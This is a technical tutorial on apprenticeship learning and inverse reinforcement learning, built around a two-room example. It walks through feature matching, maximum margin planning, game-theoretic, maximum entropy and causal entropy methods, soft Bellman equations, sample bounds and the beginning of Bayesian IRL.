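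Mixing policies lets the learner match an expert that chooses its actions at random. Suppose the expert presses button 1 with probability 5/6 at each step in Left, and stays in Right once it gets there. Its feature expectations are (4, 6). Starting from the same first policy, the projection algorithm gets weights of (−6, 6) and again finds the policy with (1, 9). The point (4, 6) lies on the line between (10, 0) and (1, 9), so the algorithm returns a mixture that stays in Left for the whole run with probability 1/3 and leaves at once with probability 2/3. Its expected reward equals the expert's for any x and y, although no single run looks like the expert's usual behaviour.

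A mixture can also be turned into one policy that randomises at every step. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem that shows how: in each state, give every action a probability proportional to the discounted number of times the mixture takes it there. In the example, the mixture's discounted counts in Left are 10/3 for button 1 and 2/3 for button 2, so the new policy presses button 1 there with probability 5/6, as the expert does. The match is exact because the features here identify the room. With coarser features, many policies and mixtures match the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them.

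### How many rounds and how many recordings

Abbeel and Ng proved that both algorithms stop after at most about

k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) )

rounds, leaving out a constant. As long as the distance to the expert exceeds ε, each round shrinks it by at least a certain proportion. For the match to hold with probability at least 1 − δ when the learner estimates μ_E from recordings, it is enough to have

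m ≥ 2k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) × log(2k/δ)

of them. Both bounds grow slightly faster than the number of features, with the inverse square of the tolerated loss and with the inverse square of 1 − γ. Neither contains the number of states, although the forward problem inside each round still gets harder as states are added.

The bound on the number of recordings is very conservative. With a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn a total reward of more than 100. To come within 10 of the expert's total, with 64 features and a 5 per cent risk of failure, the formula requires about 100,000 recordings. Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far fewer.

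### The grid and the driving simulator

The first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16 by 16. The agent moved as in Ng and Russell's smaller grid, with a 30 per cent chance of a random move. Each region had one feature, and about nine regions in ten carried no reward. When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the two algorithms converged at similar speeds over 30 rounds, though the projection version was slightly faster.

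Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of recordings and compared their method with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region from the expert's most frequent or average choices there. Apprenticeship learning came close to the expert's performance after only a few recordings, far fewer than the first copying method needed. The regional rules were too crude ever to reach that level. The comparison somewhat favors apprenticeship learning, because its score was that of the best policy on its list, which the experimenters could identify because they had chosen the true reward.

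In the second experiment, one of the authors drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. The third style kept to the right lane and went off the road to avoid cars. The fourth drove off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. The fifth stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. There were 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

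After 30 rounds for each driving style, Abbeel and Ng picked a policy by inspection, and in every case it reproduced the style. No true reward existed, so the evidence is their judgement of the driving and a comparison of features between the demonstration and the learned policy. For the nasty driver, the collision feature was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. Lane use matched less closely, with 46.7% of the time spent in the middle lane in the demonstration and 32.0% in the learned policy.

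### Why the weights need not be the expert's

Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the reward weights. Most of the weights they found in the driving experiment made sense, with collisions negative for the nice driver and positive for the nasty one. The middle-lane driver's weights were odder, with −0.51 for the right lane and −0.02 for driving off the road on the right. Nothing in that style suggests that a driver forced out of the middle lane would prefer the grass to the right lane.

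Adding the third room, Attic, to the small example shows how this happens. The expert still goes from Left to Right, so its feature expectations are (1, 9, 0). If the first policy stays in Left, the first weights are (−9, 9, 0), which rank Attic above Left. If the first policy goes to Attic and stays there, the weights are (0, 9, −9), which rank Left above Attic. In both runs, the learner matches the expert perfectly one round later. But if the door to Right is then locked, a new agent trained on the first reward goes to Attic, while one trained on the second stays in Left. This difference comes entirely from the arbitrary starting policy. The guarantee applies to the learned policy in the environment of the demonstrations, not to the reward reused elsewhere.

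Neu and Szepesvári (2007) objected in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that the guarantee also depends on how the designer scales the features. If a collision matters a thousand times as much as a moment in the wrong lane, but the designer puts both features on the same scale, the algorithm treats a mismatch in collisions as no worse than an equal mismatch in lanes. The theorem still holds, because it limits the size of the weights in the designer's units, but a loss of ε may then be large compared with the expert's total reward.

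Neu and Szepesvári tested this on 10 by 10 grids with five random features. They measured the squared difference between the learned policy's action probabilities and the expert's. The max-margin algorithm's average error was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 after a random linear transformation and 0.247 after adding noise. Their own method adjusts the reward by gradient steps until its policy resembles the expert's. Two of its three versions stayed below 0.02 throughout, but the third, which used plain gradients, rose to 0.026 after the transformation and 0.138 after the noise. This measure suits their method, which minimises it directly, while Abbeel and Ng aim only for a policy with the same value as the expert's. Still, designers rarely know the right features exactly, so the sensitivity to noise is a practical weakness.

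### Maximum margin planning

Feature matching produces a policy for one environment, but a robot that plans routes outdoors needs a reward that works on maps it has not seen. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, therefore trained on several maps at once, each with a route chosen by a teacher, and looked for one set of reward weights whose best routes resemble the teacher's on all of them. They did not claim that the teacher has such a reward.

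Their method starts from a loss L, which measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the teacher did not. It then solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (ζ₁ + … + ζₙ)

subject to w·μ_E,ᵢ + ζᵢ ≥ the maximum over policies π of [ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) ], for each demonstration i

The demonstration must score better than every alternative by at least that alternative's loss, so the more a route differs from the demonstration, the larger the margin must be. The slack variables ζᵢ let a demonstration fall short of its margin for a penalty, which the user sets through C.

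In the two rooms with the original expert, let the loss be 1 for each press of button 1, with discounting. Each press puts the agent in Left instead of Right on the next step, which lowers the discounted return by 0.9(y − x). This drop must be at least 1, so y − x must be at least 1.11, and the smallest weights that achieve this without slack are about x = −0.56 and y = 0.56. The margin rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

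Ratliff and colleagues solve the problem iteratively. In each iteration, they add the loss to the current reward, which temporarily makes the wrong places more attractive, and run an ordinary route planner on the result. They then shift the weights towards features that are more common in the teacher's route than in the planner's. Any fast planner works, so the method handles maps that are too large for a general quadratic programming solver.

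Using features from a satellite image, the planner learned from a single example route either to follow roads or to hide among trees in a different part of the map. In a second test, on laser data from a helicopter, the learned routes mostly kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass. A classifier that predicted the teacher's next move was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but its routes were poor because a few wrong turns can ruin a route.

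The method works poorly when demonstrations are imperfect. In the two rooms, no reward gives the hesitant expert a margin over every other policy. If y is above x, leaving Left at once is better than hesitating; if x is above y, staying for good is better; and if they are equal, all policies tie. Slack keeps the problem solvable, but the solution is a compromise between violated constraints, and the resulting planner doesn't hesitate as the expert did.

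In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) considered this a significant drawback, since it arises whenever people act imperfectly or the model omits something they care about. They tested maximum margin planning on 7,403 taxi trips in Pittsburgh. Its predicted routes shared 75.3 per cent of their distance with the drivers' real ones, compared with 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route, a rule that learns nothing from the drivers, and 78.8 per cent for their own probabilistic method.

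### Playing against the worst reward

Feature matching has a different problem with bad experts, because the learner does almost as well as the expert and also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this upper limit. They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature, meaning whether more of it is good or bad, and writes every feature so that more is better. The weights are then never negative, and they add up to 1. The learner looks for the mixture of policies ψ that attains

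v⋆ = max over ψ of the min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

This is a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a policy to get as far ahead of the expert as possible, and the other player chooses the weights that make this lead as small as possible. The value v⋆ is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same whichever player moves first, and if the weights are chosen first, the learner can respond with an optimal policy for them, which does at least as well as the expert.

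When some policy beats the expert on every feature, v⋆ is positive. In the hesitant expert example, suppose the designer knows that time in Right is good and time in Left is bad. The features become "in Right" and minus "in Left", and the expert's totals are (6, −4). Going to Right at once gives (9, −1), so the learner beats the expert by 3 on both features, and therefore by 3 overall however the weight is divided between the features. If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v⋆ falls to zero and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

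The two players are a device for computing a policy. The recordings still come from one expert in an environment that does not respond strategically. The player that chooses the weights represents the learner's ignorance of the reward and takes no actions in that environment. Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents is a different problem, because the recordings show several decision-makers who affect one another and the learner must infer each one's reward.

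To solve the game, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on all features. In each round, they solve the forward problem for the current weights and compute the new policy's feature expectations. They multiply each weight by a factor that shrinks as the policy does better on that feature relative to the expert, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the features where the learner is weakest. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds, and with enough rounds and recordings it earns at least the expert's value plus v⋆ minus ε.

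The number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's approach grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. For k = 64 features, these terms are about 4 and 266, before the other factors. The advantage is smaller when the tolerated error, ε, is small. Zahavy and colleagues showed that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique from 1956, and this result removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. They then added steps that take weight away from unhelpful policies, so that the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), compared with about 1/ε² for Syed and Schapire's approach. But the improved version's speed depends on the geometry of the set of feature expectations, which is hard to know in advance.

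Syed and Schapire tested their method in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm reproduced this exactly, while their method kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied that too, but their method drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road.

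By these measures, their learner drove just as it did in a separate test with no expert, so it improved on the bad expert because of the signs of the features, not the demonstrations. This counts as an improvement only if those signs are right. The bad expert behaves much like Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver, who wanted to hit other cars, and someone trying to reproduce that driver would consider the safe policy a failure.

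### Matching value in current work

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) apply apprenticeship learning to language models. A mathematical question may have millions of correct answers that differ in wording, but a model needs to give only one. They treat the question as the state and the whole answer as a single action, and they assume that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known, limited class. Under this assumption, the usual training, which maximizes the probability of the demonstrated answers, can fail. A method similar to Syed and Schapire's learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many answers are possible.

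Choosing one answer involves no later states, but when actions have lasting consequences, matching the expert's value without copying its behaviour takes the learner to states the expert never visited. Suppose the learner can represent the expert's action-value function but has only fixed recordings and no access to the environment. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that any algorithm then needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or with the complexity of the policies the expert might be following. Their algorithm avoids this by asking the expert what it would do in the states the learner reaches. It too computes its policy by solving a game, between a policy and a candidate action-value function.

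Abbeel and Ng never question the expert in this way. Their guarantee has no term for the number of states because the learner already knows the transition probabilities or has a simulator. Syed and Schapire sketched a version that estimates the transitions from the expert's recordings alone, but the number of recordings its guarantee requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of states.

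## How does maximum entropy choose among the possible rewards?

More than one policy can match the expert's feature expectations. In the two rooms, both the projection algorithm's mixture and the hesitant expert's own policy have feature expectations of (4, 6). Pressing button 2 with probability 2/3 at every step in either room also matches them, since it gives 9 × 2/3 = 6 for Right. The three policies earn the same total under any x and y, but they lead to different predictions about what the expert will do next.

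Ziebart and colleagues made this choice using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Among all probability distributions that agree with the data, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P log P. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the principle selects the least committed distribution that still fits. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a game that provides one argument for the principle. An opponent picks the true distribution from all those that fit the data, and the forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The maximum entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

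### A distribution over paths

Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle to whole paths. Suppose for now that transitions are deterministic. Write ζ for a path, f_ζ for its feature counts (the features of its states added up, here without discounting) and f̃ for the average counts in the recordings. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f_ζ = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

The standard method attaches a number called a Lagrange multiplier to each constraint, which acts as a price for violating it. Let θ be the list of multipliers for the features and c the multiplier for the total probability. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives

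−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + c = 0, which rearranges to P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The problem did not mention a reward, but θ·f_ζ is what the path would earn if θ were a list of reward weights. Paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable.

For example, suppose an agent starts in Left and presses two buttons, and the recordings show that it spends an average of 1.8 of the next two steps in Right. Several distributions match this average. If the agent spends both steps in Right in 90 per cent of runs and neither in the other 10 per cent, the entropy is 0.33. If it spends both there in 80 per cent of runs and exactly one in the rest, split evenly between the first and the second, the entropy is 0.64. The maximum entropy solution is 81 per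 cent for both, 9 per cent for only the first, 9 per cent for only the second and 1 per cent for neither, with an entropy of 0.65. This solution makes the two presses independent, since the average gives no evidence of a connection between them. An extra step in Right multiplies a path's probability by 9, so y − x is the natural logarithm of 9, or 2.20.

### Fitting the weights

The average log-probability of the recorded paths is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), and its gradient is

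f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f_ζ

The gradient of the recordings' log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the expert drives on motorways more than the model predicts, a gradient step raises the weight on motorways. The gradient is zero when the counts match, so the weights that make the recordings most probable also solve the original problem of matching feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee about the expert's unknown reward still applies. With deterministic transitions, every local maximum of the log-likelihood is also a global maximum.

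Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected counts in two passes, because the number of paths grows too quickly to list them all: it is exponential in the path length.

1. Going backward, start with Z_s = 1 in every state. Then repeatedly compute Z_{s,a}, which is exp(reward of s) times the average Z of the next state after action a, and set Z_s to the sum of Z_{s,a} over all actions. Z_s adds up the weights of all the ways to continue from s.
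2. The probability of action a in state s is Z_{s,a} / Z_s.
3. Going forward, start from the initial state and use these probabilities to compute how often the agent is in each state at each time step.
4. Add up the frequencies over time and multiply them by the features of each state.

The sum Z can be infinite if paths have no maximum length, even when every reward is negative. Suppose a state has two actions that loop back to it, each with a reward of −0.5. Each additional loop doubles the number of paths and multiplies their weights by 0.61, so the total grows by a factor of 1.21. Ziebart and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward weights avoid this problem if every recorded path ends after finitely many steps.

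### Whole paths or single actions

Earlier probabilistic methods, including Neu and Szepesvári's, applied the exponential rule to each action separately. In state s, the probability of action a was proportional to exp(Q⋆(s, a)), where Q⋆ is the value of taking a and then behaving optimally. Ziebart and colleagues gave an example with three routes from A to B that earn the same reward. Route 3 branches off at the start, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later. The action-level model gives the two first moves equal probability, so route 3 gets 50 per cent and routes 1 and 2 get 25 per cent each. The path-level model gives each route one third, because the backward pass computes a Z for the shared stretch that is twice as large as route 3's.

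The action-level probabilities would also change for the return trip from B to A, even though the roads are the same. Sequence-labelling researchers call this effect label bias. The action-level model compares a path only with the alternatives at each junction, so paths through parts of the map with many junctions lose probability. As a result, the best route may not be the most probable one. Fitting is also harder because the action-level likelihood can have several local maxima.

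Giving equal probability to paths with equal reward is not always right either. The ratio between two paths' probabilities depends only on their own rewards, however much the paths overlap. If routes 1 and 2 differ only in which side of a small square they pass, a driver may think of them as one route, and the better prediction would be 25 per cent for each of them and 50 per cent for the third route. Each trivial variant added to the map would move the path-level model further from that prediction.

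### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which served as states, and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers cut the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remainder and tested on the other 7,403 trips. The 22 features measured the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, and counted the turns of each kind. Each trip had its own MDP, in which reward stopped accumulating at the destination, but all trips shared one set of weights. To save time during training, the researchers compared each real route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes rather than with every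 possible one.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log-probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level model, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level model, cheapest path by its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
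| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Its lead over the action-level model was only about one percentage point of distance, but its lead in log-probability was more impressive. The difference of 1.06 means that the maximum entropy model typically gave the driver's real route 2.9 times as much probability. The choice between paths and actions therefore matters more when someone needs probabilities than when they need a single best guess.

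Better features helped at least as much as the better model of choice. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, the same team (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues) added the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion as features. The shared distance rose to 82.6 per cent and the share of closely matched trips to 61.0 per cent. The fastest-route rule scored 72.5 and 44.0 per cent in that comparison, almost the same as before, so the gain probably did not come from easier trips.

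A probabilistic model can also be used to infer where a driver is going. By Bayes' theorem, a destination becomes more probable when the route so far is an efficient way to reach it, so a taxi heading west is unlikely to be going to an eastern suburb.

### When chance affects the outcome

On a road network, the driver's turns determine the path, but in other environments the path also depends on chance. For these environments, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on behaviour.

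Gleave and Toyer give an example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, of how this fails. A safe road reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half of the time and otherwise ends in a ditch. The goal has a reward of 1 and the ditch −100. Without discounting, the safe road has a weight of e, the lucky shortcut ½e and the unlucky shortcut almost nothing. After rescaling, the model predicts the safe road two thirds of the time, the lucky shortcut one third of the time and the ditch almost never. No real agent can produce this pattern, since half of all attempts at the shortcut end in the ditch. The prediction is also poor because the shortcut's average reward is −49.5.

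The inferred reward is wrong as well. Suppose the expert always takes the safe road. Lowering the ditch's reward hardly changes the model's predictions, because the unlucky path already has almost no weight. The learner can only fit the data by giving a large reward to the halfway point of the safe road, so the expert's caution appears in the inferred reward as a preference for the detour.

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) derived the path-level model for random transitions. Among the distributions over paths that match the feature counts, they looked for the one closest to what the transitions alone would produce. They proved that the original two-pass algorithm from 2008 does not always compute this model's expected counts correctly, and they wrote an exact version. In a test with 50 recordings on FrozenLake, a 4 × 4 grid of slippery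 ice, the exact algorithm's inverse learning error, summed over states, averaged 55, compared with 634 for the original.

Exact computation doesn't remove the flaw in the model, because the distribution over paths can still change the odds of chance events. One result from Snoswell and colleagues fits this explanation. Even an optimal agent reaches the goal on FrozenLake only about 82 per cent of the time. When they kept only the successful runs, which selects for luck as the path-level model does, the error fell to zero.

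They also tried both algorithms on 19,359 taxi routes in Porto, where only the starting point was random. The exact version predicted routes best, and the 2008 algorithm did far worse than choosing the shortest route. This doesn't contradict the Pittsburgh results, because the features differed and the Pittsburgh team had trained on a restricted class of good routes.

### Causal entropy

The usual remedy is to count only the randomness that the agent controls. The entropy of a whole path is the sum of two parts, the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the environment's responses. The first part is called causal entropy:

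H(π) = E[ −log π(a₀ | s₀) − γ log π(a₁ | s₁) − γ² log π(a₂ | s₂) − … ]

Each term in the causal entropy depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition each action on the full sequence of states, including later ones, as if the agent could foresee the outcomes of chance events. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the part that causal entropy leaves out as a bonus for randomness in the environment, which would attract the learned policy to unpredictable states.

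Ziebart and others introduced maximum causal entropy IRL in 2010, and it has become the standard form. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) starts from the same principle but uses long-run averages instead of discounted totals. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when transitions are deterministic, because the environment's part of the entropy is then zero. The taxi results therefore count as evidence for both models.

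*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* (2021) argues that the original justification for maximum causal entropy needs further assumptions about cause and effect. In the paper's example of two interacting time series, maximum causal entropy gives the same distribution as the paper's own causal principle, though the two are justified differently.

### The soft Bellman equations

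Maximum causal entropy IRL looks for the policy with the highest H(π) whose feature expectations μ(π) equal the expert's, μ_E. Attaching a list of multipliers θ to the matching constraint turns this into

minimise over θ the maximum over π of [ H(π) + θ·μ(π) − θ·μ_E ]

which is called the dual problem. For a fixed θ, the last term does not depend on the policy. The inner problem is then an ordinary forward problem with reward θ·φ, except that the agent also collects −log π(a | s) for each action it takes. The multipliers are again reward weights.

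To solve the inner problem, consider a single state in which each action a has a known value Q(a). The agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a) [Q(a) − log p(a)]. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier that keeps the sum of the probabilities at 1, makes p(a) proportional to exp(Q(a)). Putting this back into the sum gives a maximum of log Σ exp(Q(a)). Applying the same step in every state gives the soft Bellman equations:

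Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summing over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

A policy of this form is called soft-optimal. The only change from Bellman's equation is that log Σ exp replaces the maximum over actions. This expression exceeds the maximum by at most log k when there are k actions. Repeated substitution still converges to a unique solution if γ is below 1. Many authors multiply the entropy by a constant σ. The policy approaches the ordinary optimum as σ falls to zero, and a uniform choice among the actions as σ grows.

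These equations also show where the 2008 model goes wrong. Its backward pass computes Z, and log Z follows the same equation as V when transitions are deterministic and there is no discounting. But when an action has several possible outcomes, the 2008 model averages their Z values, while the soft Bellman equations average their V values. For the shortcut, averaging the Z values and taking the log gives log(½e¹ + ½e⁻¹⁰⁰), or about 0.31, while averaging the V values gives −49.5.

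Gradient descent on the dual finds θ. The gradient is μ(π) − μ_E, so each round solves the soft Bellman equations for the current weights, computes the resulting feature expectations and moves the weights a small step in the direction of μ_E − μ(π). Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm used a similar difference as the reward itself. Here the weights accumulate these differences until the feature expectations match, which gives one policy and one list of weights instead of a mixture of policies.

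### The two rooms with a soft-optimal expert

Each button leads to the same place from both rooms, so the two rooms offer the same future after the current step, and V(Right) − V(Left) equals y − x. Button 2 is then better than button 1 by 0.9(y − x) in either room, and the probability of pressing it is

π(button 2) = exp(Q₂) / (exp(Q₁) + exp(Q₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9(y − x)))

This is the logistic function of 0.9(y − x). If Right is worth 1 more than Left, the expert presses button 2 about 71 per cent of the time. If we observe it pressing button 2 in 90 per cent of cases, then 0.9(y − x) is the logarithm of 9, and y − x is about 2.44. The earlier example with two presses gave 2.20 because it had no discounting.

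Under the strict definition of optimality, a reward of zero everywhere and the rewards (−300, 700) both explained the expert's behavior. Under the maximum entropy model, an expert with zero reward would press each button half of the time, and one with rewards (−300, 700) would practically never press button 1. We can infer how much worse an option is, in units of σ, from how often the expert picks it. Adding a constant to both rewards still doesn't change the policy, and when the reward can depend on the action, many more rewards share the same soft-optimal policy.

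The hesitant expert shows how much the result depends on the features. When the only features to match are "in Left" and "in Right", maximum causal entropy selects the third policy from the start of this section, which presses button 2 two thirds of the time in both rooms. The inferred y − x is 0.77. The real expert never leaves Right. The learner would need a feature for pressing button 1 in Right to capture this.

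When an expert is perfectly consistent, no finite estimate is best. If every recorded press is button 2, for example, a larger y − x always makes the data more probable. Researchers therefore penalise or limit the size of the weights, and that penalty or limit then determines the estimate, as R_max did in Ng and Russell's linear program.

### Random choices or hidden reasons

Economists had derived the same equations two decades earlier from different assumptions. In Rust's model of the bus engines, each action a has an observable reward R(s, a) plus an extra term ε(a), which the decision-maker sees and the researcher does not. For example, Zurcher might have known that a mechanic was free on a given day. The decision-maker always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a), but the choices look random to an observer who cannot see ε.

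Rawat and Rust show how this leads to the soft Bellman equations. Suppose each ε(a) is drawn independently at every step from a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, with mean zero and scale σ. Then the probability that action a is best is exp(Q(s, a)/σ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions, and the average value of the best action is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). With σ = 1, these probabilities are the soft-optimal policy and this average is the soft value. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

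Here the entropy bonus can also be read as the average hidden reward of the actions the agent chooses. When the agent chooses action a, the action's average hidden reward is −σ log π(a | s). Suppose σ = 1 and an expert presses button 1 only 10 per cent of the time and button 2 otherwise. It presses button 1 only when it has a strong reason, so the hidden reward of those presses averages 2.30, compared with 0.11 for button 2. The average over all presses, 0.33, is the entropy of the choice.

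The two interpretations predict the same choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions can show which is right. Gleave and Toyer treat departures from the best action as random mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention a third interpretation, in which the entropy represents the effort of gathering information about the options, but so far this interpretation works only for one-off decisions.

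The difference matters when someone uses the inferred reward to judge whether a change would benefit the expert. Suppose the expert presses button 2 90 per cent of the time, and somebody removes button 1. The data and the inferred reward are the same whether the expert pressed button 1 by mistake or for hidden reasons. If the presses were mistakes, each earned the expert 2.20 less reward than button 2 would have, so removing button 1 makes the expert better off by 0.22 per press on average. If the expert had hidden reasons, it can no longer act on them and is worse off by 0.11 per press.

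How we interpret the expert's variation also affects what a new agent should do. If the variation is error, an agent trained on the inferred reward should drop the entropy bonus and always press button 2. If the variation reflects hidden reasons, that agent will do worse than the expert unless it can find out what the expert knew.

The hidden-reasons story also makes it easier to see when the formula is likely to fail. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel and independence assumptions restrictive and say economists adopted them largely to make computation easier. A driver who avoids a bridge for fear of heights will avoid it again tomorrow, but the model draws a new ε each time, so it would treat this lasting preference as a series of coincidences.

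### How many recordings the estimate needs

The estimate of 2.44 came from a known probability of 90 per cent. With 100 recorded presses, 90 of them on button 2, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.37, and with 10,000 presses it is about 0.037. The squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

Until recently, the guarantees for entropy-regularised IRL in general were weaker than this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proved that two kinds of error fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of recorded runs. One is the squared error in the reward weights, with each direction weighted by how strongly it affects behaviour. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over paths and the learner's, minus the smallest divergence achievable by any reward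 in the class. Earlier bounds on the learner's excess loss fell only with 1/√n. With 100 times as many runs, the old bounds shrink by a factor of 10 and the new ones by a factor of 100.

The recordings enter the dual objective only through the average feature counts, whose error is of order 1/√n for n recordings. This error tilts the objective slightly and shifts its minimum by a distance of the same order. The objective is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so the loss from a small shift is proportional to the square of the shift, which is of order 1/n.

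The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of steps and rewards that are weighted sums of bounded features. It also requires every change in the weights to affect behaviour, which rules out features that only add a constant. The expert need not be soft-optimal, and the recordings need not cover every state. If transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert's behaviour exactly, no estimator of the weights can improve on the rate by more than logarithmic factors.

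Economists usually estimate their models by maximum likelihood, which gives the same answer as the dual problem when data are unlimited. With a finite sample, the two agree only if transitions are deterministic. If transitions are random, the two objectives differ by a term that measures the expert's luck in the recordings, meaning how far the values of the states it reached exceeded their expected values. This term averages to zero over infinitely many runs but not over 50. It also makes the likelihood nonconvex in general, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum, while the dual remains convex.

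The dual may need more data in exchange. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect maximum likelihood to use random data more efficiently. They leave open whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and fast when transitions are random, even for small tables of states.

They also compare their rate with behavioural cloning. In the deterministic case, a reward with d weights needs about as many recordings as a cloned policy with d parameters. IRL therefore needs less data when a few reward weights explain a complicated policy, but cloning does better when the policy is simple and no reward in the class produces it. Their results are purely theoretical.

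*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects the two approaches more directly. It bounds the error of an estimated policy, then uses the soft Bellman equations to recover a reward from that policy. Since many rewards fit the policy equally well, it selects one by least squares and proves a convergence rate for the estimate of that reward.

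## How can uncertainty about the reward be represented?

Ng and Russell's linear program and the maximum entropy method each return one reward, even when many others fit the recordings about as well. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed giving every candidate reward a probability. The learner starts with a prior, a distribution over rewards that expresses its assumptions before it sees any behaviour. It then uses the recordings to update the prior to a posterior, the distribution over rewards given that behaviour.

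### Prior, likelihood and posterior

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a reward R given demonstrations D is

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

where ∝ means "proportional to". P(R) is the prior, and P(D | R), the likelihood, is the probability that an expert with reward R would behave as recorded. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal action value:

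P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q⋆(s, b)), summing over all actions b

The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert's ability to choose well and plays the same role as 1/σ in the soft-optimal policy. The expert's policy doesn't change over time, so the likelihood of a whole recording is the product of these probabilities. This action-level model is odd in that Q⋆ is calculated as if the expert will act optimally from the next step onwards, although the formula allows for a mistake at every step.

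The prior over rewards depends on the problem. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between −R_max and R_max if we know nothing about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero if most states have rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends if a few states are goals.

Suppose that in the two rooms y − x is −2, 0 or 2, with equal prior probabilities, and that α = 1. As with the soft-optimal expert, the probability of pressing button 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.9(y − x))) in either room. We see the expert press button 2 nine times and button 1 once.

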